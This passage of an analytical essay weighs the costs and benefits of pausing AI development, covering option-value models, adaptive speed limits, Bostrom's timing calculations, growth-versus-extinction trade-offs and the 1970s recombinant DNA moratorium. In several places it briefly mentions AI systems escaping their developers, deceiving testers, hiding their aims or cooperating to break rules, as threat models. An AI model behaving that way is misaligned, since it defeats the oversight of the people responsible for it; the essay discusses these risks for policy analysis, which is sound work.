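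In the same example, half of the sectors can't switch back, and a disaster does damage worth between one and five times their output. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. If the new one improves by 2.6 percent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years, and if it improves by 3.8 percent, almost 60. A faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly because the possible damage also grows faster, and because a short delay gives up only a small part of the large total benefit. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

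Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too quickly, since they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

This is a good argument for caution about putting AI into schools or power grids, but a weaker one for caution about superintelligence. In the model, the damage occurs in the sectors that have adopted the technology, while a superintelligence might escape from the company that built it before anyone else had used it. Years without harm would also be weak evidence against the treacherous turn that Bostrom describes.

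Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed however widely they use the technology. They call this a simplification and accept that people might learn from early use. Gans (2024) examines that possibility in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*.

### Learning by scaling and learning by waiting

The worked example shows why it matters whether a company learns by waiting or by building. Suppose a company would learn nothing by waiting, but could build a tenth of the technology now and find out within a year whether it is safe. The tenth is worth 2.5, and the chance to build the rest if it proves safe is worth 0.9 × 63 = 56.7. Starting small is therefore worth 59.2, compared with 25 for building everything now.

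This assumes that a tenth of the technology can do only a tenth of the damage. If the small version could already do the full 150 in damage, starting small would be worth 18.7, less than building everything at once. Trials are a safe way to learn only while the technology being tested is too weak to cause the full damage.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning in one model. People learn by doing as they scale a technology up, and by waiting as time passes at a given scale. The two can interact, since a side effect may become visible only after a technology has been in use long enough. Learning by doing risks scaling up something dangerous, while waiting delays the technology's benefits.

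A company decides how far to scale and a regulator tries to influence it. They make these assumptions:

- The technology is either good, in which case more of it is better for society, or bad, in which case more of it is worse.
- The company can raise the scale but never lower it.
- The company is keener on risk than society is, because it escapes some of the harm or takes a disproportionate share of the gains.
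- The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but the regulator doesn't know how much more.
- The regulator can tax the company or forbid it to go beyond a certain scale.

An adaptive speed limit caps how far the company may scale in each period, and the regulator adjusts the cap as it learns. For example, it might let the company double the computing power of its largest training run every year, but allow no increase after a year in which tests reveal that models are hiding their aims.

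Koh and Sanguanmoo first prove that such a limit gives society the best possible worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows and however much it likes risk. The right limit is the scale the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself. No policy can guarantee a better outcome than the regulator would get that way, because the company may know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and the limit never does worse. If the company scales up to the limit, it does what the regulator would have done. If it stops short, it has probably learned something discouraging or wants to keep its options open. When a company that likes risk has reason to slow down, society benefits too.

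The paper's other theorem concerns whether a regulator would stick to its policy. This matters because a company that expects the rules to change may act strategically to influence the new ones. When the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both provides the full guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it midway.

The "worst case" here covers everything the company might know or want, but not everything the AI might do. The regulator still starts with a probability that the technology is bad and chooses the cap with the highest expected value. A regulator who thinks the danger is negligible could set a cap too high to slow anyone, and a very alarmed one could set it at zero. The theorems therefore support regulating with a speed limit, but they don't show that today's pace is too fast. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave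 open where the limits should be, who should decide them and how to enforce them. Their model also has only one company, so it doesn't cover a rival in another country that ignores the cap.

In their main results, they treat time only as a way to find out whether a technology is dangerous. They add that time can also make it less dangerous, for instance by letting people write laws or do safety research, and that a speed limit is still the best policy when this effect is included.

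### What would extra time teach?

All these models assume that somebody learns something while waiting. Amodei thinks little would have been learned during the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023. The AI models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment problems to prepare for advanced AI to studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". But he considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. He believes companies could greatly reduce the danger if they used an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability.

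Koh and Sanguanmoo agree that the 2023 proposal was premature in hindsight, because stronger models had not caused significant harm by the time they were writing, and building them had taught people a great deal. The lack of harm is weak evidence on its own, since a precaution can be sensible even if the danger never materializes. The point about learning is stronger, because researchers now have examples of AI agents cooperating to break rules, which they could not have obtained by spending more time with a 2023 chatbot.

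*We're not ready*, an essay from the time of that debate, argues for starting early. It puts the risk of transformative AI within a few years at more than 10 percent and argues that adequate protection could not be ready by then. Information security alone might take years to build, and nobody could predict when the necessary breakthroughs in alignment would come. The author would have had the world pause immediately if the decision had been theirs alone.

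The two sides have partly different uses of time in mind. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes risk evaluation (the ability to track and forecast how dangerous AI development is) from safety progress (the ability to develop new capabilities safely). Amodei's comparison with bacteria is convincing about experiments on the models, but it doesn't apply to securing a data centre against spies or training government inspectors. People could have started that work in 2023, and it would be just as useful now.

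Suppose a one-month pause delays all later AI development by one month, no matter when the pause happens. A month in 2023 would then be about as useful as a month in 2026 to people who write laws or build secure data centres, but alignment researchers would gain more from the later month because they could study models that more closely resemble the dangerous ones. If companies and governments will tolerate only limited delay, this is a good reason to save most of it for later. But someone who always waits for more informative models may miss the last chance to stop.

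The claim that now is the right time to pause also deserves some suspicion when it comes from a leading company. In *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a blogger finds it hard to take Anthropic's support for an optional pause seriously. He or she recalls that the same people worried in 2019 about GPT-2, a model that now seems quaint, and points out that a pause would be convenient for a company that would keep earning billions in revenue. Both points are reasons to ask a company that wants to pause what it will study and which results would make it resume or extend the pause, though neither shows that Amodei is wrong about what can be learned from current models.

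Others think a year or two is far too short. Lifland (2026) says in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, even if AI speeds up safety research. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project and wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible.

Nobody knows how quickly researchers would learn. But the earlier arithmetic, with its invented payoffs, suggests that a year of waiting is worthwhile if they catch more than 6 percent of the dangerous cases, even if they don't solve alignment in that time. They may fail to catch even that share if good behaviour in today's models reveals little about systems that are more capable than their supervisors, and a reassuring study would then make people more confident without making them safer.

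### When the delay itself is hard to reverse

Option value favours waiting because people can still build later. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, as when a company buys equipment that has only one use. Gollier and colleagues cite a climate model in which this reverses the usual advice. A country has a reason to spend less on pollution control at the start if it can't quickly get the money back after learning that the damage is low.

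The AI winter that wolajacy expects after a pause would be hard to reverse, since only slow improvements in chips would still drive progress. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that AI development would stay paused for an extremely long time. Grace compares the worry to that of someone on fire who doesn't want help putting it out in case they never get warm again, and argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe.

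In the worked example, if there is a chance *q* that a pause becomes permanent, waiting for a perfect answer is worth 63 × (1 − *q*), which is more than 25 as long as *q* is below about 60 percent. If the study catches only a quarter of the dangerous cases, that limit falls to about 23 percent. The risk of never restarting therefore matters much more when people expect to learn little.

Institutions can also be hard to reverse. Belrose (2023) argues in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that the global governance needed to enforce a pause would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. This objection is strongest against a worldwide ban with intrusive enforcement and much weaker against a company that stops voluntarily.

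People can also design a pause to be easier to end. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes one in which a single company stops its frontier training but resumes if its example doesn't lead others to stop. The company would keep its researchers by moving them to alignment and product work, so it would be in a good position to start again.

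## What delay costs

Even during a pause that ends on time, people die who might have benefited from advanced AI. Nick Bostrom has estimated the loss from delay in two papers, published 23 years apart, that seem to reach opposite conclusions. They differ mainly in whose interests he counts.

### If future people count fully

Bostrom (2003) argues in *Astronomical Waste* that an advanced civilisation could support an enormous number of happy lives with the energy that stars now give off into empty space, so every year of delay in reaching that stage loses some of those lives. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains about 10 trillion stars. If 10 billion people could live around an average star, each second of delay loses more than 10 trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, each second loses about 10²⁹ potential lives.

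Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though the losses from delay seem to call for the greatest possible hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can cause or prevent last for years or decades. If the stars could support people for a billion years, a ten-year delay would lose one part in 100 million of the total. An extra percentage point of extinction risk would mean an expected loss of 1 percent, or 10 million years' worth. Bostrom therefore says that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

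The 10 million years describes how long a delay would be worth accepting for a better chance of survival, not how long to wait. On this view, waiting is worthwhile only while it makes humanity's survival more likely. If a pause made extinction even slightly more likely, the same arithmetic would count heavily against the pause.

### If only existing people count

The calculation treats a life that never begins as a loss. A person-affecting view does not, because it counts only people who exist or will exist anyway. On that view, extinction is bad because it harms the people it kills.

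Bostrom also considered the person-affecting view in 2003. Extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each of the 6 billion people then alive, which he called a large disaster but comparable to poverty, hunger and disease. He added that some of them might live to benefit from advanced technology if it came soon. Someone who holds this view therefore has to balance the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the technology arrives.

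In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs the risk of building superintelligence against the harm of delaying it. Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy had compared building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks it is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, because 170,000 people already die every day and everyone else will eventually die too.

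His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

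(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

The general formula allows for a change in the quality of life. With a constant yearly risk of death *m*, life expectancy is 1/*m*, and a life of quality *q* is worth *q*/*m* in total. Let *m*₀ and *q*₀ describe life now, and *m*₁ and *q*₁ life after a successful launch. The launch is better for existing people if (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁ is greater than *q*₀/*m*₀, which means

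*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

The table gives the highest danger at which launching now is still better than never launching. Two of its rows also assume that people value each year 3 percent less than the year before it, which is a medium discount rate in Bostrom's paper. This discounting adds 0.03 to both *m*₀ and *m*₁.

| Life expectancy after success | Life as good as now | Life twice as good |
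|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% |
| 1,400 years, future discounted | 44% | 72% |
| 60 years | 33% | 67% |
| 60 years, future discounted | 15% | 58% |

The 97 percent figure therefore depends on people living very long lives and caring as much about the thirteenth century of their lives as about next year. But even the lowest figure in the table is far above the 1 percent chance of extinction that Bengio calls unacceptable.

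### How long to wait

Few people who want to slow AI down propose never building superintelligence, so the more useful question is when to launch it. Waiting gives researchers time to make the launch safer, but some people die before it happens.

A simplified case shows how the two effects compare. Ignore the years people live before the launch, on the ground that they are few next to 1,400. Someone alive today then wants the best chance of both living until the launch and surviving it. Let *p* be the chance that the launch kills everyone, and let it fall at a rate *k* per year. Waiting slightly longer raises the chance of a good launch, in proportion, by *kp*/(1 − *p*) per year. It lowers the chance of being alive to see it by 2.5 percent per year, since an average of 40 years left corresponds to that yearly risk of death. So the best time to launch is when

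*kp*/(1 − *p*) = 0.025.

If the left side is already smaller than that at the start, waiting isn't worthwhile. The table assumes that *p* starts at 50 percent.

| Rate at which the danger falls, per year | Best wait | Danger at launch | Chance that a person alive today benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 8 years | 33% | 54% |
| 10% | 9 years | 20% | 64% |
| 20% | 7.5 years | 11% | 74% |
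| 50% | 5 years | 5% | 85% |

Moderate safety progress justifies the longest wait. Very slow progress removes less danger in a year than ordinary deaths add, and very fast progress soon leaves too little danger to justify waiting longer. If the starting danger is 50 percent, the longest justified wait is a little over nine years, and it occurs when the rate of safety progress is about 8 percent.

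The initial danger also affects how long to wait. If it is 5 percent, waiting is worthwhile only if researchers can reduce it at a rate of almost 50 percent a year. If it is 95 percent and falls at just 2 percent a year, the best wait is about 27 years. Bostrom finds the same pattern in his fuller models. Most of the best waits he calculates are under ten years, and long ones require a very high initial danger and fairly slow progress. If the danger is extremely high and never falls, the best choice is not to launch at all.

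He then changes the assumptions one at a time. Discounting the future makes the centuries after a launch less valuable, so people have less reason to hurry. In the 10 percent case, a 3 percent discount rate lengthens the wait given by his full formula from about 9.5 years to 11.6. But if life after the launch is much better than life now, discounting shortens the wait, because impatient people want the better life sooner. In the extreme case where the years before launch hardly matter, a 3 percent discount rate works like extra mortality and cuts the wait to about 3 years.

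Most people also dislike gambling with their lives. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them at once. Adjusting for this aversion, using figures from health economics, lengthens the waits somewhat.

His advice changes more when the rate of safety progress varies over time. He expects researchers to learn fastest after they have a system capable of superintelligence but before anyone deploys it widely, because they can then study the system itself and use it to help with the work. He supposes a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then diminishing returns. He sums up the resulting advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of these scenarios, the best plan is to pause for months or a few years once the system exists, and in some it is best to speed up beforehand to reach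 that productive period sooner.

That plan requires someone who can pause between building the system and deploying it. It also assumes that developers can hold the finished system safely while they study it. If the main danger is that it escapes or deceives its testers, as in a treacherous turn, part of the danger arrives before the pause begins.

### How many deaths, and whose

The 2.5 percent yearly risk of death in these calculations overstates the deaths during a short delay. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. The rates differ because deaths are concentrated among the old, while a model with a constant yearly risk spreads them evenly. Using 0.75 percent instead of 2.5 lengthens the best wait in the 10 percent case from 9 years to about 20. The right answer is between the two, because the people now alive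 will face a higher risk of death as they age.

The best date also differs from person to person. In the 10 percent case, someone with ten years left to live would want to launch now, while someone with 60 years left would want to wait more than 12 years. Bostrom says people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and, in many cases, less time. A government that gives extra weight to the worst off, as many philosophers think it should, therefore has a reason to hurry.

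One could answer that the interests of a child of eight should decide, because a person of 80 has already had a full life. Bostrom thinks this intuition comes from the illness and loneliness that often accompany old age now, which better medicine might remove. He also cites a study in which hospital patients aged 80 or over said how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two thirds would give up at most a month.

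All this assumes that the medicine arrives and that everyone gets it. Trials take years, and a treatment may stay too expensive for most of the world. A lag between launch and cure makes the launch less valuable, but it does not by itself justify a longer wait, since delaying the launch delays the cure by the same amount. Medical progress from other sources does justify a longer wait. If ordinary research, or AI no stronger than today's, halved the yearly risk of death from 2.5 to 1.25 percent, the best wait in the 10 percent case would rise from 9 years to 15. Bostrom models this effect but thinks such a breakthrough is more likely if superintelligence is still decades away. People who want a long pause therefore have a good reason to fund research on ageing.

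A harder problem is that adding up life-years, though a reasonable way to compare treatments for one patient, ignores how the years are shared among people. Bostrom notes that *x* can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. By the simple formula, this would be an improvement, but hardly anyone would accept it.

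### Future people and consent

The mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position abhorrent. In *Full speed ahead!*, he first objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, after years of emphasising the enormous number who might live later. Bostrom says openly that he leaves other people's interests for future work. Häggström sees this as a way to make a bold claim and retreat to a modest one when challenged, and he holds Bostrom responsible for choosing which half of the analysis to publish first.

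Bostrom has replied to critics that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He says it may be part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers often work out what a single theory implies. He has also said that the 97 percent result shows only that launching would raise life expectancy under the model's assumptions, not that such a danger is acceptable. The paper draws no policy conclusion. These are fair replies, but the surgery comparison encourages readers to treat a result about one moral view as advice for everyone.

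A little concern for future generations favors a much longer delay. In the 10 percent case, people who care only about themselves would launch after 9 years, when the danger is 20 percent and their chance of benefiting is 64 percent. If they gave up a tenth of that chance, they could wait about 19 years, which would lower the danger to about 7 percent.

Someone who counts future people fully would wait longer. For that person, the harm in waiting is the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity, rather than the deaths of 2.5 percent of people each year. If that chance is 0.1 percent, the best wait is 39 years, by which time the danger from the launch has fallen to 1 percent. With the same technology and the same rate of safety progress, the best wait is 9 years if only people alive today count.

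Häggström also thinks that Bostrom misdescribes what living people want. He expects that the average person, if offered a life of 1,000 years in exchange for a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, would find the offer absurd. Bostrom considers that old people may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but replies that young people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake, and that the two probably cancel out. But this covers only love between people now alive. The wish that humanity should continue has no counterpart in favor of an earlier launch. Bostrom has answered that governments in practice care little about people in the distant future, which is true but doesn't show that they are right to.

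The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent. A surgeon asks the patient first, but a company that launches superintelligence affects everyone, including people who never agreed to it. Häggström accepts that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban. He asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population and complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Bostrom has said that the decision probably won't come from an ideally legitimate process, so what matters is how people can improve it at the margin.

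Nobody asks the people who will die during a delay for their consent either. But the survivors can revisit a decision to wait, while a launch that kills everyone is irreversible. This is a reason to require more agreement before a launch than before a pause, although it does not determine how much.

### Growth against extinction

People might hurry towards greater wealth as well as longer life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much danger of extinction people should accept in order to become richer. He supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year that people use it. He made up the 1 percent for illustration.

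To compare the two, he needs a dollar value for a year of life. Economists estimate it at about $250,000, based on how much Americans pay to reduce their risk of death or accept to increase it. That is roughly six times the average American's annual consumption. A 1 percent chance of losing everything in a given year therefore costs about 6 percent of a year's consumption, while the growth is worth 10 percent, so people should go ahead. If the danger is 2 percent a year, the cost rises to 12 percent, and they should never start.

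People should also stop using AI at some point even if the danger stays at 1 percent. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and another year of life is worth more. How quickly this happens depends on *γ*, the measure of risk aversion from the discussion of learning. If *γ* is 1, the value of a year rises so slowly that people should keep using AI for 40 years. They would face a one in three chance of extinction and, if they survived, would be 55 times as rich. If *γ* is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total danger of 4 percent. Economists commonly use both values.

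In a second model, people face the danger once, when they adopt AI, and the model gives the largest danger they should accept. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year.

| *γ* | AI raises growth to 10% a year | AI gives unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10%, and AI halves mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
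| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Unlimited wealth adds little when *γ* is 2 or 3, because the well-being that consumption can provide then has an upper limit. Longer life makes much more difference. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units" because both concern whether people are alive, so extra years don't lose their value as extra money does. Wealth alone is therefore a weak reason to risk extinction, and an argument for speed has to include the medical benefits.

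Giving more weight to the future doesn't always favour caution in this model. With *γ* at 2 and unlimited consumption, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if mortality stays the same, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if AI halves mortality, because future generations would also live longer and more people would be alive at any time.

This seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste* because the two works compare different options. Jones compares adopting AI with never having it, so refusing deprives every future generation of longer lives. If people can instead adopt AI later, when it is less dangerous, future generations lose almost nothing. Jones accepts that waiting for a lower risk may be best but leaves that option out of the model. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden extended the model to cover pauses, then announced in August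 2025 that an error in the code had affected the results. In the corrected results, some pause is best under certain assumptions.

Jones also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each individual faces the same chance of dying. He admits that many people disagree, and that their view would lead to lower limits. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives one reason to disagree. People can partly make up for their own deaths by having children they care about, but nobody can make up for extinction that way.

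### Danger that builds up and danger that comes in steps

All these calculations involve two kinds of risk. State risk grows with the time spent in a situation, while step risk arises once with each advance. For a single person, ageing is a state risk and the launch of superintelligence is a step risk. Humanity as a whole also faces state risks, such as nuclear war and engineered plagues.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) show in *Existential Risk and Growth* that stopping technological development can be the most dangerous choice when there is state risk, which builds up for as long as a dangerous state lasts. If technology stopped today and left a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe every year, humanity would have a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and almost no chance of lasting 10,000. A long future is possible only if the annual risk eventually falls towards zero, which requires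 getting through the dangerous period. A dangerous period of 50 years at 0.1 percent a year carries a total risk of about 5 percent. Getting through it in 25 years at the same annual risk would cut the total to about 2.5 percent.

They also give a reason to expect safer times later. Richer people have less use for extra consumption and more to lose, so they are willing to give up more for safety. The hazard rate may therefore rise at first and then fall, much like pollution in some countries as they grew rich. In one simulation, humanity has about a 65 percent chance of long-term survival, and a sudden ten-year jump in technological progress raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

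Total step risk, by contrast, doesn't depend on speed if each new technology has the same chance of causing a catastrophe no matter when people develop it. Doubling the pace raises the total only if it more than doubles the risk per year, for instance because people have less time to check each step.

When both kinds of danger are present, there is a best speed. In an invented example, the next stage of AI takes a year at today's pace. State risk is 0.1 percent a year. Step risk is 0.4 percent a year at today's pace and rises with the square of the pace.

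| Pace | Time taken | State risk | Step risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 1 year | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Half | 2 years | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| A quarter | 4 years | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Halving the pace is best here, and quartering it is no safer than carrying on as before. If the two starting dangers were swapped, doubling the pace would be best. A later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the pace with the least total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". *Strategy* (2026), a blog post about the paper, quotes a passage saying that the safest pace may have a limit if faster experimentation raises the danger more than proportionally.

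This is a strong argument against permanent stagnation, but it doesn't settle how fast AI should advance. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mainly consider speeding up all technology together. They say that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for making pathogens may reduce risk more than changing the pace of all technology. An intelligence explosion would be an uneven acceleration, in which AI capability might advance faster than defences and laws. They also assume that governments eventually respond well to danger, and concede that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse the result. People who fear an intelligence explosion largely fear such a failure, because governments would have months to do what normally takes them years.

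State risk should still worry people who favour a long pause. Existing AI can help criminals and armies, and a pause gives them more time to use it before better AI can help stop them. Bostrom adds that chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, so developers could jump several stages at once when it ends, which would make the step more dangerous.

### If the wait never ends

Delay would do the most harm if people never built superintelligence. On a person-affecting view, the harm would be that everyone now alive would die at about the usual age. On the view in *Astronomical Waste*, a permanent ban could itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would lose most of its potential.

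A temporary pause could become permanent without anyone intending it. wolajacy expects investors to leave. Bostrom suggests a psychological route, comparing it to a swimmer who has decided to go in but keeps hesitating because the water is cold. Each time the launch date arrives, the danger is immediate and the benefits are distant, so people postpone the launch again. Repeated delays could happen even if nobody is inconsistent. The people in charge at any time may be neither very old nor very sick, so they would prefer to wait a few more decades, and their successors would reason the same way.

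*Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a 2023 blog post, puts the chance that humanity holds off indefinitely at roughly 1 to 10 percent, assuming the technology is not too difficult and civilisation survives the next few decades. Getting everyone to pause seemed incredibly hard to its author, and sustaining the pause seemed just as hard.

With safety progress of 10 percent a year, an existing person's chance of benefiting rises from 50 to 64 percent after a nine-year wait. A chance of about 21 percent that the pause never ends would cancel that gain, but a chance below 10 percent would not. With progress of 5 percent a year, waiting raises the chance of benefiting only to 54 percent, and an 8 percent chance of a permanent pause would cancel the gain.

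Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, because somebody would eventually go ahead. He worries more about endless postponement under a single dominant developer, or an international body with broad discretion over when to proceed. Those arrangements also make it least likely that a rival will ignore a pause and cause it to fail.

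## How past precautions turned out

Models can estimate how long a delay would be worth accepting, but they can't show whether people would keep to it or use the time well. Earlier precautions give some evidence on both. Writers on AI often cite a pause that biologists agreed to in 1974.

### A pause in gene splicing

In 1971, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to splice bacterial genes into SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard about the plan and telephoned to object. He worried that the hybrid could get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg consulted colleagues and put off that part of the work, as Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*.

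By 1973 a new enzyme had made it much easier to combine DNA from different species. In July 1974, a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. The first could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second joined DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. Other gene splicing could continue, but the committee asked scientists to think carefully before putting animal DNA into bacteria.

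Nobody had evidence that such organisms would hurt anyone. Specialists at a 1973 meeting had found no proof that any known virus caused cancer in people. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, with no visible effect on cancer rates. Francis Black of Yale warned the same meeting that safety measures would mean fewer grants and slower progress against cancer. "It behooves us to accept some risk," he said, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

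Many scientists disliked the moratorium, but everyone observed it. In February 1975, about 150 of them, from 13 countries, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next. A large majority agreed that work should resume with safeguards. Four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson, who had helped call for the moratorium.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the agreement into detailed rules in 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers. Some experiments also required bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH funded most of the research and could withhold money from anyone who broke the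 rules. Most companies complied voluntarily.

The NIH then loosened the rules in stages, as Johnson (1982) describes in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*. It relaxed them in December 1978 and added a procedure for revising them. In 1980 it lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80 percent of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted all research with K-12. But when two scientists proposed making the whole code voluntary, the NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep it mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. Congress considered several bills, including one to stop all the research until the risk had been assessed, but passed none.

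### Success or false alarm?

Twenty years after the Asilomar conference, two of its organisers, Berg and Singer (1995), wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that the scientists who had seen no risk were, by overwhelming consensus, right. They reported that millions of experiments had caused no documented hazard to public health. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, say that the fears seem to have been greatly overstated, but also call Asilomar a remarkable success. Both judgements can be right if the precautions were sensible given the evidence at the time.

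It is harder to credit the precautions with keeping people safe. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on AI regulation, says that tiered containment "enabled decades of transformative research" without a public health incident. But if the organisms were harmless, there would have been no incident even without containment.

The better-supported benefit is political. Berg and Singer think the scientists' caution helped them avoid restrictive national laws. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's admission that they had feared "crippling restrictions on molecular biology". *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) judges this motive more harshly. It argues that the organisers kept biological warfare and human genetic engineering off the agenda, and presented the rest as a technical problem that only biologists could judge. *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) defends leaving those applications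 out because they were far in the future, while scientists were about to do the experiments. For biological warfare, the NIH committee gave a better answer in 1982, when it pointed out that an international treaty already banned it.

The moratorium lasted about seven months, but the strict rules that followed lasted almost four years, so an assessment of the precaution's drawbacks should focus mainly on the rules. Fredrickson also writes that scientists could settle the question of danger only by doing the experiments they had forbidden, a difficulty that anyone planning an AI pause will recognise. Biologists got round it by working with weakened bacteria in sealed rooms. By 1977 they had concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ.

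### Missed warnings and alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency published two large collections of case studies, both titled *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, in 2001 and 2013. In most of the cases, people had some evidence of a danger and nobody acted on it. The subjects include asbestos, leaded petrol and benzene, according to slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013). For each case, the contributors ask when the first plausible warning came and how societies responded.

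These histories show that waiting for proof can do great harm, but not how often early warnings are right, because the editors mostly picked warnings that had already come true. While preparing the first volume, they invited industry representatives to send examples of needless precaution, but received none they considered suitable.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had described as overregulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence had shown with at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the risk did not exist. Four of the 88 cases met both conditions.

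| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| People raised an alarm, but no regulator acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

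Hansen and Tickner's evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. They published an earlier version of the review with Martin Krayer von Krauss, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that this version called risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. The category of "real" risks is broad, and includes monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer, alongside asbestos in schools and the destruction of the ozone layer.

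The 32 undecided cases matter more, because if half of them turned out to be harmless and the other half dangerous, there would be 20 false alarms and 44 real risks, instead of 4 and 28. The definition also leaves out precautions that people take on their own. For example, many British parents refused the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine because of a supposed link with autism, but the case doesn't count because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Recombinant DNA isn't on the list, although the early NIH rules for work with the E. coli strain K-12 seem to meet both conditions.

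Even correct verdicts on all 88 cases would mainly show how often critics of regulation are right when they complain. To learn how often precaution is a mistake, researchers would have to start from a list of precautions that includes the ones nobody complained about.

In one of the cases, officials took the side effects of a precaution into account. In the 1970s, scientists found that nitrites, which manufacturers add to bacon and ham, can form carcinogens in the body. But nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning, so US officials decided against a ban. Instead, they ordered manufacturers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, almost all bacon had no detectable carcinogens of this kind, and the meat was still protected against botulism.

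### A vaccine too early and a technology too late

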